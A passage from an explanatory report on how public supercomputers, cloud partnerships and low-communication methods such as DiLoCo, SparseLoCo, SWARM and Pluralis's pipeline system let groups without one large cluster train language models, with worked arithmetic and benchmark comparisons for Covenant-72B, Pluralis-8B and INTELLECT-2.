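Public centres usually ask for a convincing research proposal instead of payment. BigScience, a collaboration of about a thousand volunteer researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, built BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. GENCI, the French public agency for scientific computing, gave the project time on the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris. In 2022 the training run used 384 A100s for almost four months, which is over a million GPU-hours and about seven times as many as Stable Diffusion took. State of AI Report lists 416 A100s at Jean Zay, so this one project had more than nine-tenths of them. BigScience worked in public and let anyone download the model. Few projects can expect a national centre to give them that much of its newest hardware for so long.

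Switzerland committed more. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre developed Apertus, an open language model released in 2025, using up to 4,096 GPUs on the centre's Alps machine. They published the training data and methods as well as the model. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule from the first section. This is more than Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 or Kimi K2.5, yet Apertus was clearly weaker than either.

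The comparison suggests that some public machines can already supply enough compute for one competitive training run. They do not supply the many earlier experiments or the experience of a team that has trained several such models. The Swiss developers also followed stricter data rules, excluding material from websites that had opted out of AI training.

Public machines are still too small for the very largest runs. At 30% of its peak speed, JUPITER could match the training compute of DeepSeek-V3.2 in about a week, but matching Grok 4's would take more than two years. Even the shorter run would need the whole machine, which many other scientists are waiting to use.

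The United States spreads its public compute among many small users. The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. A related programme, ACCESS, approves small requests quickly and sends large ones to competitive review. Both can help a newcomer study or adapt a model, but compute divided among so many teams will not be enough for any of them to train a leading one.

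Public provision has not reached everyone equally either. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities accounted for about three-quarters of the computing time on these national systems. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre that will run a permanent NAIRR. Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, which is about $35 million every six hours. The NSF award pays for organising the service, and the chips will cost extra, but the difference in scale is still very large.

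### What competition authorities found

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide details of their partnerships. Its staff described the terms in a report a year later. The cloud companies had received shares in the developers or rights to some of their revenue, and in some cases the right to be consulted on decisions or to be the exclusive supplier of certain services. The developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud.

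The staff saw several ways this could harm competition. Other developers might find it harder to get compute and engineers. OpenAI and Anthropic might find it expensive to change suppliers, and the cloud companies could learn confidential details about models that competed with their own. The staff described these as risks and did not conclude that any company had broken the law.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in 2024 that it could not review either Amazon's or Google's partnership with Anthropic as a merger. In March 2025 it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI, finding that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gone on to gain control. These decisions settled only whether merger law applied, so they do not resolve the FTC staff's concerns.

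Microsoft replied that its partnership with OpenAI promotes competition and innovation. Amazon and Anthropic said that Anthropic remained independent and free to work with other suppliers. Later contracts support the claim about other suppliers, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic now depends on a single cloud company. Anthropic has the four agreements in the table, and State of AI Report lists OpenAI commitments of $300 billion to Oracle, $250 billion to Microsoft and $38 billion to Amazon.

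The worry about access for groups other than OpenAI and Anthropic is harder to dismiss. Contracts of this size reserve capacity years in advance, but they also pay for data centres that might not otherwise exist. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. OpenAI and Anthropic can play suppliers off against one another because every cloud company wants their business. Ommer's group had no such bargaining power in 2021, even though it had a better design for an image generator.

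## Training across distant sites by synchronising less often

A group without a cluster could still try to combine GPUs at several sites, if the connections between the sites can carry the traffic. That traffic depends on how often the sites exchange results and how much they send each time.

By the first section's estimate, one exchange of gradients for Stable Diffusion's image network takes about 15 minutes over a home connection of 60 megabits per second, or 7.6 minutes each for sending and receiving. The first public version of the model took 431,000 training steps, so with an exchange at every step the communication alone would last

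431,000 × 2 × 7.6 minutes ≈ 12.5 years

If the sites trained alone for 500 steps at a time, they would need only 862 exchanges, which would take about nine days. The computing would take about a week on hardware as fast as the original 256 GPUs, so the whole run would last some 17 days. That would be acceptable if a model trained with so few exchanges is about as good as one trained in a cluster.

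### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method of this kind is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. A site can be a single machine or a whole data centre, and the GPUs inside it exchange gradients at every step as usual. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe the procedure between sites, which repeats in rounds:

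1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains alone for *H* steps, called inner steps.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is its pseudo-gradient.
4. The sites average their pseudo-gradients and use the average to update the copy they all started with. This is the outer step, and the next round begins from the updated copy.

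With θ for the parameters, the calculation is

pseudo-gradient of a site = θ_start − θ_site

θ_next = outer step(θ_start, average pseudo-gradient)

Suppose two sites train the one-parameter model from the first section, which starts at *w* = 2 and should reach 3. One site has only the example with input 2 and output 6, and the other has only the example with input 1 and output 3. After three steps alone, the first site has reached 2.78 and the second 2.27. Their pseudo-gradients are −0.78 and −0.27, which average about −0.53. If the outer step subtracts this average from the starting value of 2, both sites continue from 2.53. Ordinary data parallelism would have reached 2.58 after three steps, but with three exchanges instead of one.

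Subtracting the average amounts to averaging the sites' models. Douillard's team found that DiLoCo produced much better models when the outer step also had momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. In their experiments, Charles and colleagues carried over 90% of the accumulated movement each round. Changes that recur across rounds therefore build up, while random ones tend to cancel out. These choices are justified mainly by their results. Charles and colleagues point out that a pseudo-gradient is generally not the gradient of any function, so the usual theory of training does not strictly apply.

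Epoch AI reports that the original DiLoCo experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. For large models, however, even rare exchanges need a fast connection. Charles and colleagues used simulations to find the link speed at which GPUs would spend half their time computing and half waiting. A model with 10 billion parameters needed about 105 gigabits per second with ordinary data parallelism and 1.4 with an exchange every 100 steps. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 324 and 4.3. Even with 300 steps between exchanges, the larger model needed 1.7 gigabits per second, 28 times the speed of the home connection.

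### Sending in the background and sending less

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic, but the sites still exchange updates to all the parameters at once while the GPUs wait. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges each at a different time. The sites keep training while a fragment is in transit and insert the updated version a few steps late. Short delays hardly affect the model's quality.

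In the Stable Diffusion example, 500 steps take about 13 minutes of computing and one exchange takes about 15 minutes. Background transfer could therefore hide most of the communication time. To hide the rest, the sites have to send fewer bits.

Quantisation reduces the data sent between sites by storing each number less precisely. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, but needs an eighth of the space of a 32-bit number. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) tested different levels of precision on a language model with 2 billion parameters. Compared with 16-bit exchanges, 4-bit exchanges raised the loss by only 0.09%. At 2 bits the loss rose by 32%, and at 1 bit by 83%, which made the model useless for most of the test tasks.

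Sparsification means sending only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Sites can combine it with error feedback, in which each site keeps whatever it did not send and adds it to the next pseudo-gradient. Without error feedback, a parameter that needs many small changes in the same direction might never receive any of them.

SparseLoCo combines DiLoCo with quantisation, sparsification and error feedback. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, give its equations. In plain notation, each site calculates

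total = β × leftover + (θ_start − θ_site)

sent = quantise(the *k* largest numbers in total)

new leftover = total − sent

and all sites then make the same update:

θ_next = θ_start − α × average of everything sent

Here β sets how much of the leftover is kept each round, and α is the outer step size. Suppose a model has two parameters, their pseudo-gradients are 1.0 and 0.4 in every round, and a site may send only one number per round. With β at 0.95, the site sends the first parameter's number in rounds one and two. The second parameter's total grows from 0.4 to 0.78 and then to 1.14, so the site sends that total in round three.

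In the Covenant-72B training run, which used SparseLoCo, each site split its parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest numbers from each. Each number took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position in the block. A block needed 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The 2-bit format worked, although it had failed in Google's test. A likely reason is error feedback, which carries the rounding errors into later rounds.

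These methods would have the following effect on the Stable Diffusion example over the home connection:

| Method | Exchanges | Time per exchange | Total communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 32 bits | 431,000 | 15 minutes | 12.5 years |
| Every 500 steps, 32 bits | 862 | 15 minutes | 9 days |
| Every 500 steps, 4 bits | 862 | 2 minutes | 1 day |
| Every 30 steps, SparseLoCo with 8 sites | 14,367 | 25 seconds | 4 days |

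With SparseLoCo, the amount of data each site downloads grows with the number of sites, because each site receives a separate contribution from every other. With 100 sites instead of eight, an exchange would take more than five minutes. A central server could add the contributions together first, but different sites select different parameters, so the sum would contain many more numbers than any single contribution.

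Nous Research, a company that organises pooled training, developed another method called DeMo, for decoupled momentum. Machines using DeMo exchange only the fast-moving parts of the gradient at every step and let the slower parts accumulate locally. DeMo assumes that the whole model fits on one GPU. *DeToNATION* extends it to machines that divide a model among their own GPUs, and reports tests on language and vision tasks. Most of the other evidence comes from language models, so the figures for Stable Diffusion are calculations about the network and don't show that the images would be as good.

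### The price in quality

Copies of a model that train separately drift apart, and averaging them loses some of their progress. Charles and colleagues measured this effect by training language models of seven sizes with one, two, four and eight copies, synchronising every 30 steps. They gave all models of the same size the same amount of text and tuned the settings separately for each method. The table compares the resulting loss, where lower is better, with that of ordinary data parallelism for three of the sizes.

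| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

DiLoCo beats ordinary training even with only one copy of the model, because the outer step helps by itself. The owner of a single cluster can use it too, so the fair comparison for eight sites is with one-copy DiLoCo. This makes the penalty for training across eight sites slightly larger than the last column shows.

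Epoch AI made this comparison and concluded that going from one node to eight is equivalent to losing a factor of about 1.5 in training compute, so eight sites with 150 GPUs between them would do about as well as a single site with 100. The penalty is much smaller for larger models. Charles and colleagues' formula for one-copy training, in which the loss falls with the 0.096th power of the parameter count and the amount of training text grows in proportion to that count, gives a rough conversion from loss to compute. By this formula, eight copies lose a factor of about 2.3 in compute at 35 million parameters but only about 1.35 at 2.4 billion.

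A loss of about a third is tolerable for anyone who otherwise couldn't do the training run at all. The loss with thousands of sites is much harder to predict. Epoch AI gives a naive estimate of a sixfold penalty for 10,000 nodes, which assumes that the penalty grows by a factor of 1.5 with every eightfold increase in the number of nodes. If the factor is 1.35 instead, the penalty is about fourfold, and if it is 2.3, about 40-fold.

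The assumption of a constant factor is also doubtful. In the 2.4-billion-parameter model, going from one copy to two raised the loss by 0.006, from two to four by 0.009, and from four to eight by 0.019. If each doubling continues to raise the loss by more than the one before, all of these estimates are too low. Charles and colleagues did not test more than eight copies.

They argue that the penalty shrinks as models grow, and it clearly did up to 2.4 billion parameters. They also trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, using settings predicted from the smaller ones. With two copies, DiLoCo still beat ordinary training at both sizes. With four, its published loss was higher than ordinary training's by 0.26% at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion. The penalty is small, but it had stopped shrinking over this range. Better tuning might have reduced it.

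Douillard and colleagues found one reason why many sites are harder to combine than a few. The pseudo-gradients of different sites are almost at right angles to one another, so the average of *M* of them is only 1/√*M* times as long as each one. The average is half as long with four sites, a quarter as long with 16, and would be a hundredth as long with 10,000.

Douillard and colleagues address this by averaging the lengths and directions of the sites' updates separately, then combining the two so that the shared update keeps its size. They applied this to the whole network except the part that represents individual tokens. With 16 sites and 2 billion parameters, the method raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5 and on image-understanding tests from 28.2 to 33.6. With eight sites, it scored 54.4 and 37.6, so doubling the number of sites still lowered the image-understanding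 score. They suggest that a larger model or more training data might reduce this loss further.

Splitting the data also limits how many sites can usefully take part. Stable Diffusion processed 2,048 pictures per step, too few to give 10,000 sites one each. DiLoCo helps because it works well with larger batches than ordinary training does. But in Charles and colleagues' experiments, the best batch size grew only with about the cube root of the number of copies. Each site's share therefore shrinks as more sites join, and each extra site helps less.

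### Linking a company's own data centres

A fast enough private link between sites may make all of these compromises unnecessary. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs in one data centre, then split the work between two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart and kept over 96% of the original speed. Epoch AI describes this as ordinary data parallelism between sites and reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in a similar way across several nearby buildings. A signal crosses 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about five milliseconds, so distance adds very little delay, and it is harder to pay for enough bandwidth.

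Low-communication training lets a company use cheaper links. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, April 2026) reported that Google's run across four American regions took less than a twentieth of the time that conventional synchronisation would have needed. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. A 0.84-gigabit link is still 14 times as fast as the home connection, but a professional data centre can easily obtain one.

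Google's main aim was to keep a run going when chips fail. In ordinary data parallelism, and in the original DiLoCo, every site has to wait for the slowest. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a central program called the syncer collects fragments of the model from whichever sites are ready. It can proceed with a single site, but waits briefly for others if there is time to spare. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more text since their last update. A site that breaks down misses some rounds and later rejoins with a current copy of the model, while the others keep training.

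Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so one failed about every 26 seconds. With eight sites, the system spent 88% of its capacity on useful work. The figure for ordinary data parallelism was 58% if it could drop the broken chips and 27% if it could not. Google's blog post compares the 88% only with the 27%, which overstates the improvement over a conventional system that can drop broken chips. The actual experiments used thousands of chips.

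A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text tests under the simulated failures, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training without failures. Training across eight sites matched ordinary training on such tests at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. These results do not rule out the penalty that Charles and colleagues measured, because test scores vary by about a point for no clear reason, and a 1% difference in loss could easily go unnoticed.

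Google also combined two generations of its chips in one run. The slowest sites were 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added further random variation in speed. When the syncer waited for all eight sites, 16% of the capacity was wasted. When it never waited, the run used all of the capacity, but the average score on image-understanding tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. The short waiting period brought the score back to 37.0 with no wasted capacity.

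In another experiment, four sites were always available and up to 12 more joined for part of the time, as they might if a company had spare chips at night. The extra sites cut training time by 38%, compared with 20% when the same chips were added using ordinary data parallelism. A method that tolerates mixed hardware and irregular hours would be just as useful to independent owners who pool their GPUs. But Google tested the method on machines it controlled, where nobody had a reason to send false results.

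### INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B

Independent owners of computing hardware have used these methods to train language models together. Prime Intellect's 2024 model, INTELLECT-1, used DiLoCo with 8-bit exchanges. Covenant AI, working with researchers at the Canadian institute Mila, published the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B in March 2026. Anyone with suitable hardware could contribute to its training, whereas Prime Intellect had approved its contributors in advance. An automatic scoring system selected and paid Covenant-72B's contributors through a blockchain.

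| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Training text | 1 trillion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Sites contributing at once | Up to 14 | Up to 20, average 16.9 |
| Hardware per site | 8 H100s | At least 8 B200s |
| Inner steps per round | 100 | 30 |
| Numbers sent | All, at 8 bits | 1.6%, at 2 bits plus position |
| Computing time per round | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
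| Exchange time per round | 8.3 minutes | 70 seconds |
| Share of time spent computing | 82% | 94.5% |

These figures come from Lidin and colleagues. Epoch AI puts INTELLECT-1's exchanges at seven minutes rather than 8.3, which would raise the share of time it spent computing to 84%. With either figure, Covenant-72B spent a much smaller share of its time waiting, although it was seven times as large and exchanged updates more than three times as often.

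Covenant-72B's figure of 94.5% of time spent computing may depend on faster connections than it first appears. Lidin and colleagues assume that each node downloads at no more than 500 megabits per second and uploads at no more than 110. After 146-fold compression, a pseudo-gradient for 72 billion parameters is still about 2 gigabytes. With 20 contributors, each site must download the other 19, or 37 gigabytes, which takes ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. Sites would then spend at most two-thirds of their time computing. The reported communication time of 70 seconds fits much better if the limit applies to each of a site's eight GPUs, giving the site about 4 gigabits per second, comparable to Google's links between its regions.

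The hardware was also far from what people have at home, since each site needed at least eight B200s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips. Twenty sites with eight each would have 160 GPUs, fewer than the 256 A100s that trained Stable Diffusion, though each B200 is much more powerful. At the average level of participation, the run needed roughly 5,500 rounds, or about 80 days without interruptions.

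At least 70 different participants contributed at some point, going by their blockchain IDs. Lidin and colleagues treat this as a minimum because an ID can change owners, but one owner could also have held several IDs. On average 24.4 sites were active at a time, so there were usually replacements when a contributor left. Participation was still lower than planned, and the team had to extend the training schedule to get through all the text. Late in the run, progress stalled until they reduced the size of the outer step from 1 to 0.65. Engineers make similar adjustments in conventional runs, but here they also had to allow for participants changing from round to round.

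Lidin and colleagues ran the same tests on several models, without giving any of them worked examples first:

| Model | Where it was trained | Tokens | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 10B | Over the internet | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| Consilience, 40B | Over the internet | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
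| LLM360 K2, 65B | In a cluster | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | In a cluster | 2 trillion | 41.7 | 45.1 | 76.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | In a cluster | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, ARC-Challenge has school science questions, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Consilience, which Nous Research trained with DeMo, did not do measurably better on MMLU than random guessing, which scores 25%, but its scores are for a version from an unfinished project. INTELLECT-1 did worse than Llama 2 7B, a smaller model trained on twice as much text. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 more favourably, estimating that it was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from the same period that used a similar amount of compute.

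Covenant-72B was the first of these pooled models to match a cluster-trained model of its own size. It narrowly beat Llama 2 70B on MMLU, with little more than half as much training text, but lost to it on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. The comparison is weak evidence about the training method because the two models used different data. Most of Covenant-72B's text came from DCLM, a web collection published in 2024, the year after Meta released Llama 2, following extensive work on filtering. The run also ended with a phase of higher-quality material, about a quarter of it instructions with answers, which may have helped with exam questions. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are not fully controlled. They also mention small experiments in which SparseLoCo beat ordinary training on some of these tests using the same data. Those experiments are better evidence for the method,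 but not at this scale.

The team then trained Covenant-72B further to follow instructions and compared it with K2's chat version. Covenant-72B scored 26.3% against K2's 19.1% on competition mathematics problems, but 63.9% against 79.0% on school-level word problems. On MMLU-Pro, the harder exam that Mertens and colleagues used, it scored 40.9% against K2's 45.4%. GPT-4.5 had scored about 85% a year earlier. Pooled training had therefore produced a model roughly as good as the best open-weight model of nearly three years before.

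For a group like Ommer's, this is still a real alternative to one large cluster. Twenty universities with one powerful server each could probably train a respectable model together, with a modest loss of quality. People with gaming computers could not join them, even with perfect compression, because DiLoCo and SparseLoCo require every site to hold a full copy of the model. Ordinary training needs 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 72 billion parameters takes up about 1,150 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of 14 H100s.

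## Dividing the work among many small GPUs

At 16 bytes per parameter, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory can train a model of about 1.5 billion parameters. That is enough for Stable Diffusion's image network but not for a language model with 8 billion parameters. Even a thousand such cards could not train the larger model using data parallelism.

Pipeline parallelism removes this limit by dividing the model's layers among machines, each of which holds one stage, a few consecutive layers. In the forward pass, the first machine runs a text through its layers and sends the result to the second, and so on to the last, which computes the error. In the backward pass, error signals go back through the machines in reverse order, and each machine uses them to calculate corrections for its own layers. A text occupies only one stage at a time, so the machines keep many texts in progress at once.

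The machines exchange activations, the numbers that a layer produces for each token. If a model has a width of 5,120, meaning 5,120 activations per token, about 21 million activations pass from one stage to the next for each text of 4,096 tokens. At 32 bits each, that is 671 megabits, which would take 11 seconds to send over a home connection of 60 megabits per second. DiLoCo's method of exchanging results less often cannot help here, because the next machine cannot start its work until the activations arrive.

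### The square-cube law

Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *SWARM Parallelism* that this problem eases as models grow wider. In their simplified model, each stage multiplies two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers, which takes about *n*³ multiplications, but sends on only *n*² numbers. Doubling *n* therefore multiplies the arithmetic by eight and the traffic by four. In a real language model that reads texts of fixed length, doubling the width roughly quadruples the arithmetic and doubles the traffic. In both cases, the GPU does twice as much work for each number it sends, so it spends less of its time waiting.

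They measured the effect using V100 GPUs connected at 500 megabits per second. The table shows the share of time the GPUs spent computing, with and without a network delay. A round trip of 100 milliseconds is typical between continents.

| Model width | No delay | 100 ms round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (the small version of Google's BERT) | 18% | 3% |
| 4,096 | 32% | 15% |
| 12,288 (as in GPT-3) | 82% | 60% |

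Faster GPUs make the problem even worse. An H100's peak speed is nearly eight times a V100's, so it would need a link nearly eight times as fast to stay equally busy.

SWARM, Ryabinin and colleagues' system, also copes with unreliable machines. Several machines hold each stage, and the software picks a route through them for each text, favouring faster machines. If a machine drops out, its work goes to another that holds the same layers. Machines also move from stages with spare capacity to overloaded ones. In a simulation based on 32 hours of real arrivals and departures, the system kept 96% of the best possible speed with these moves and 83% without them.

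The team trained a language model for about four weeks on 400 T4s (small data-centre GPUs), and it learned about as well as the same model on 128 A100s. The model's unusual design suited slow links because it used the same parameters for many layers in a row. In a speed test, the T4s ran this design at 92% of the speed a perfect network would have allowed, and an ordinary design at 46%.

### Squeezing activations into a small subspace

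Activations are harder to compress than gradients. When many machines average their gradients, compression errors partly cancel out. But in a pipeline, each stage works on the activations from the previous stage, so a compression error at one boundary affects all the later layers.

In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) avoid such errors by changing the model itself. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total carried through the network. They restrict every layer's output to the same few directions. Suppose the total has four numbers and each layer can add only multiples of (1, 2, 0, −1). If one layer adds three times this pattern and the next subtracts it once, the total is (2, 4, 0, −2). A machine can then send just the number 2, and the receiver can rebuild all four numbers.

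The words of the text also contribute to the total, and their contribution does not fit into so few directions. Every machine therefore keeps a fixed table of it. For a text with activations *X*, the calculation is

sent = (*X* − *F*) × *U*

recovered = sent × *U*ᵀ + *F*

where *F* is the part from the table, *U* describes the shared directions, and *U*ᵀ is *U* with its rows and columns swapped. With about 51 directions instead of 5,120, the traffic falls 100-fold. The 11-second transfer then takes 0.11 seconds. The same trick works for the error signals in the backward pass.

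Pluralis Research, the company behind this method, calls it lossless. The transmission is lossless, but restricting what layers can write might still make the model worse. Ramasinghe and colleagues argue that the restriction does little harm, because the relevant parts of ordinary models drift towards a few directions during training anyway. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters across four regions and report that it learned as well as one trained over data-centre connections.

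Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026) reported less favourable results from an independent test in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*. They compared models of 150 million to 1 billion parameters trained on equal amounts of text and found that subspace networks were substantially less accurate than uncompressed ones. Their own method, which lets each boundary learn its own directions, came within 1% of uncompressed training and beat subspace networks by 5%. Both teams were promoting their own methods, and the independent test stopped at 1 billion parameters, so it is still unclear how much the restriction reduces accuracy in larger models.

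### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis first tried the approach in public with a 7.5-billion-parameter model and more than 1,700 consumer GPUs. According to Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, machines often failed to finish averaging their results, and some averaged with only a tenth of their peers.

For its next run, Pluralis built a new system, which Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agora*. Pluralis used it from 14 May to 23 June 2026 to train Pluralis-8B, a language model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of educational web text. Over the 40 days, outsiders contributed 330 machines, most of them with consumer GPUs. These machines joined the run 669 times and left 607 times, including repeats.

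Like SWARM, Agora routes each text through one machine per stage. Programs called trainers, which need no GPU, carry the activations from stage to stage. Each trainer handles one text at a time, so the run needed 745 of them to keep the GPUs supplied. Machines with the same stage each update their own copy of its parameters. Every 20 steps they average 5% of these parameters in the background, so each parameter is averaged once every 400 steps. The copies drift apart in between, so the backward pass has to go through the same machines as the forward pass. In a test with a smaller model, choosing the machines again for the backward pass left the loss about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps.

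A new contributor's copy of the model is out of date by the time it has downloaded, and averaging it in would make the others' copies worse. The newcomer therefore spends 400 steps only receiving averages and another 100 training on real texts before its results are included, which takes about seven hours at roughly 50 seconds a step. With this precaution, arrivals caused no visible jumps in the loss. Around step 40,000, many contributors left at once and the loss rose briefly, but it recovered within a few thousand steps.

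The system processed about 170,000 tokens per second. That was 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations the pooled GPUs could theoretically perform, or 63% of the efficiency of an H100 cluster training a Llama model of similar size. Their combined peak speed equalled that of about 40 H100s, but they did the work of about 25 in a cluster. On these figures, a cluster would have needed about 21,000 H100-hours for the whole run, which would cost about $80,000 at the $3.75 an hour that Sehwag's team assumed. Avraham and colleagues count 3.1 × 10²² operations for the run, roughly 60% of the estimate for Stable Diffusion and a fifteenth of what Covenant-72B took.

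Pluralis-8B reached a training loss of 2.41. To measure the effect of the scattered hardware, Pluralis trained the same model on a uniform cluster for 27,000 steps, less than half of the 60,000 in the distributed run. The cluster's loss was "slightly" lower, but Avraham and colleagues give no figure. Both runs used the same compression and sparse averaging, so the comparison doesn't show how those methods affected the loss. Pluralis also stopped the distributed run early. Its settings allowed for 154,900 steps, enough for all 1.3 trillion tokens of the dataset, so the model missed the later part of the schedule, when smaller updates usually lower the loss further.

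### How much of the run was Pluralis's own

Outsiders could join only the five middle stages. Pluralis ran the first and last stages alone and kept four machines in each middle stage.

| Part of the model | Layers | Machines | Peak speed, trillion operations per second | GPU utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 6 | 8 from Pluralis | 4,030 | 87% |
| Five middle stages | 4 each | 4 from Pluralis and about 12 from contributors in each | 27,658 in total | 42–50% |
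| Last stage | 6, plus the output layer | 16 from Pluralis | 8,061 | 81% |

Avraham and colleagues do not state Pluralis's share of the computing power, but the first and last stages alone had 30% of it. If the company's 20 machines in the middle stages were as fast as its other machines, its share was about 56%. Pluralis also did at least three-eighths of the actual work on the layers, since 12 of the 32 layers were in stages it ran alone.

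Pluralis also kept control of the coordination. Its machines did all the averaging, because a contributor who left halfway through could have spoiled a round for everyone. A central service checked each applicant's hardware and software, assigned it to a stage and issued a pass that Pluralis could decline to renew. Pluralis stored the saved copies of the model. The paper acknowledges that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". It also describes a model whose full parameters no single party ever holds. No contributor held them all, but Pluralis had machines in every stage and could have assembled the whole model.

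The run was permissionless in that anyone who met the requirements could apply. The requirements included a GPU from an approved list with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, as well as 80 gigabytes of system memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. Most gaming computers would fail at least one requirement. The median contributor had 504 gigabytes of system memory, far more than a home computer usually has, so many of the "consumer GPUs" were probably in servers. About a fifth of the machines used the L40S, a data-centre card.

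Adding contributors would not have sped up training indefinitely. Pluralis admitted at most 60 at a time. The last stage was the bottleneck, but the company chose not to add machines there because more copies of that stage would have drifted further apart and slowed learning. Above the minimum connection speed, extra bandwidth made no difference to how much work a contributor did. Contributors with the longest network delays processed about 40% less than those with the shortest, though they also tended to have weaker GPUs.

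A larger model should suit this system better because, by the square-cube law, doubling the width would halve the bandwidth needed for a given amount of computing. But a larger model also needs either more memory per machine or more stages, and every extra stage adds a round trip through a trainer. Pluralis-8B is good evidence that training can work despite slow links and constant turnover at 8 billion parameters, but weaker evidence that outsiders could manage without a company supplying half the hardware and all the coordination.

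### Generating attempts far from the trainer

Reinforcement learning offers another way to divide the work. Developers use it after the main training to teach a model to reason or write code. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

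The attempts are independent, so the machines that generate them do not need to communicate with one another. They also need much less memory, because running a model takes about 2 bytes per parameter instead of the 16 needed for training. Only the machines that update the model need a fast network.

Prime Intellect, the start-up behind INTELLECT-1, divided the work this way to train a model with 32 billion parameters, as Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) explain in *INTELLECT-2*. The company started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it on 285,000 problems in mathematics and programming. A trusted cluster updated the model, while outside machines made 16 attempts at each of 256 problems per round. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part.

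After each round, the cluster sent out the 62 gigabytes of new parameters, which took 14 minutes on average. Instead of waiting, the outside machines kept generating attempts with parameters at least two rounds old, so the transfer wasted almost no computing time and the cluster was rarely idle. In a trial with a smaller model, using parameters up to four rounds old did no harm. Outside machines did about four times as much computing as the cluster, a much larger share than contributors supplied to Pluralis-8B.

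Prime Intellect could also check strangers' work with little computation. Each machine submitted its attempts at the problems along with a fingerprint of the model's internal numbers. A trusted machine could recompute these fingerprints up to 100 times as fast as the attempts were generated, because it processed the finished text all at once instead of word by word. The system assigned the problems, so contributors could not pick easy ones. Anyone caught cheating faced a penalty and exclusion.

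A contributor would still need at least three gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each to hold the 62 gigabytes of parameters. Downloading the parameters at 60 megabits per second would take 2.3 hours, and the cluster would finish about six more rounds in that time.

The model itself improved only slightly:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
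| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the gain there is less than one problem. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the extensive reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already undergone. The run showed that the method works over the internet, but it was a poor test of how much the method can improve a model.

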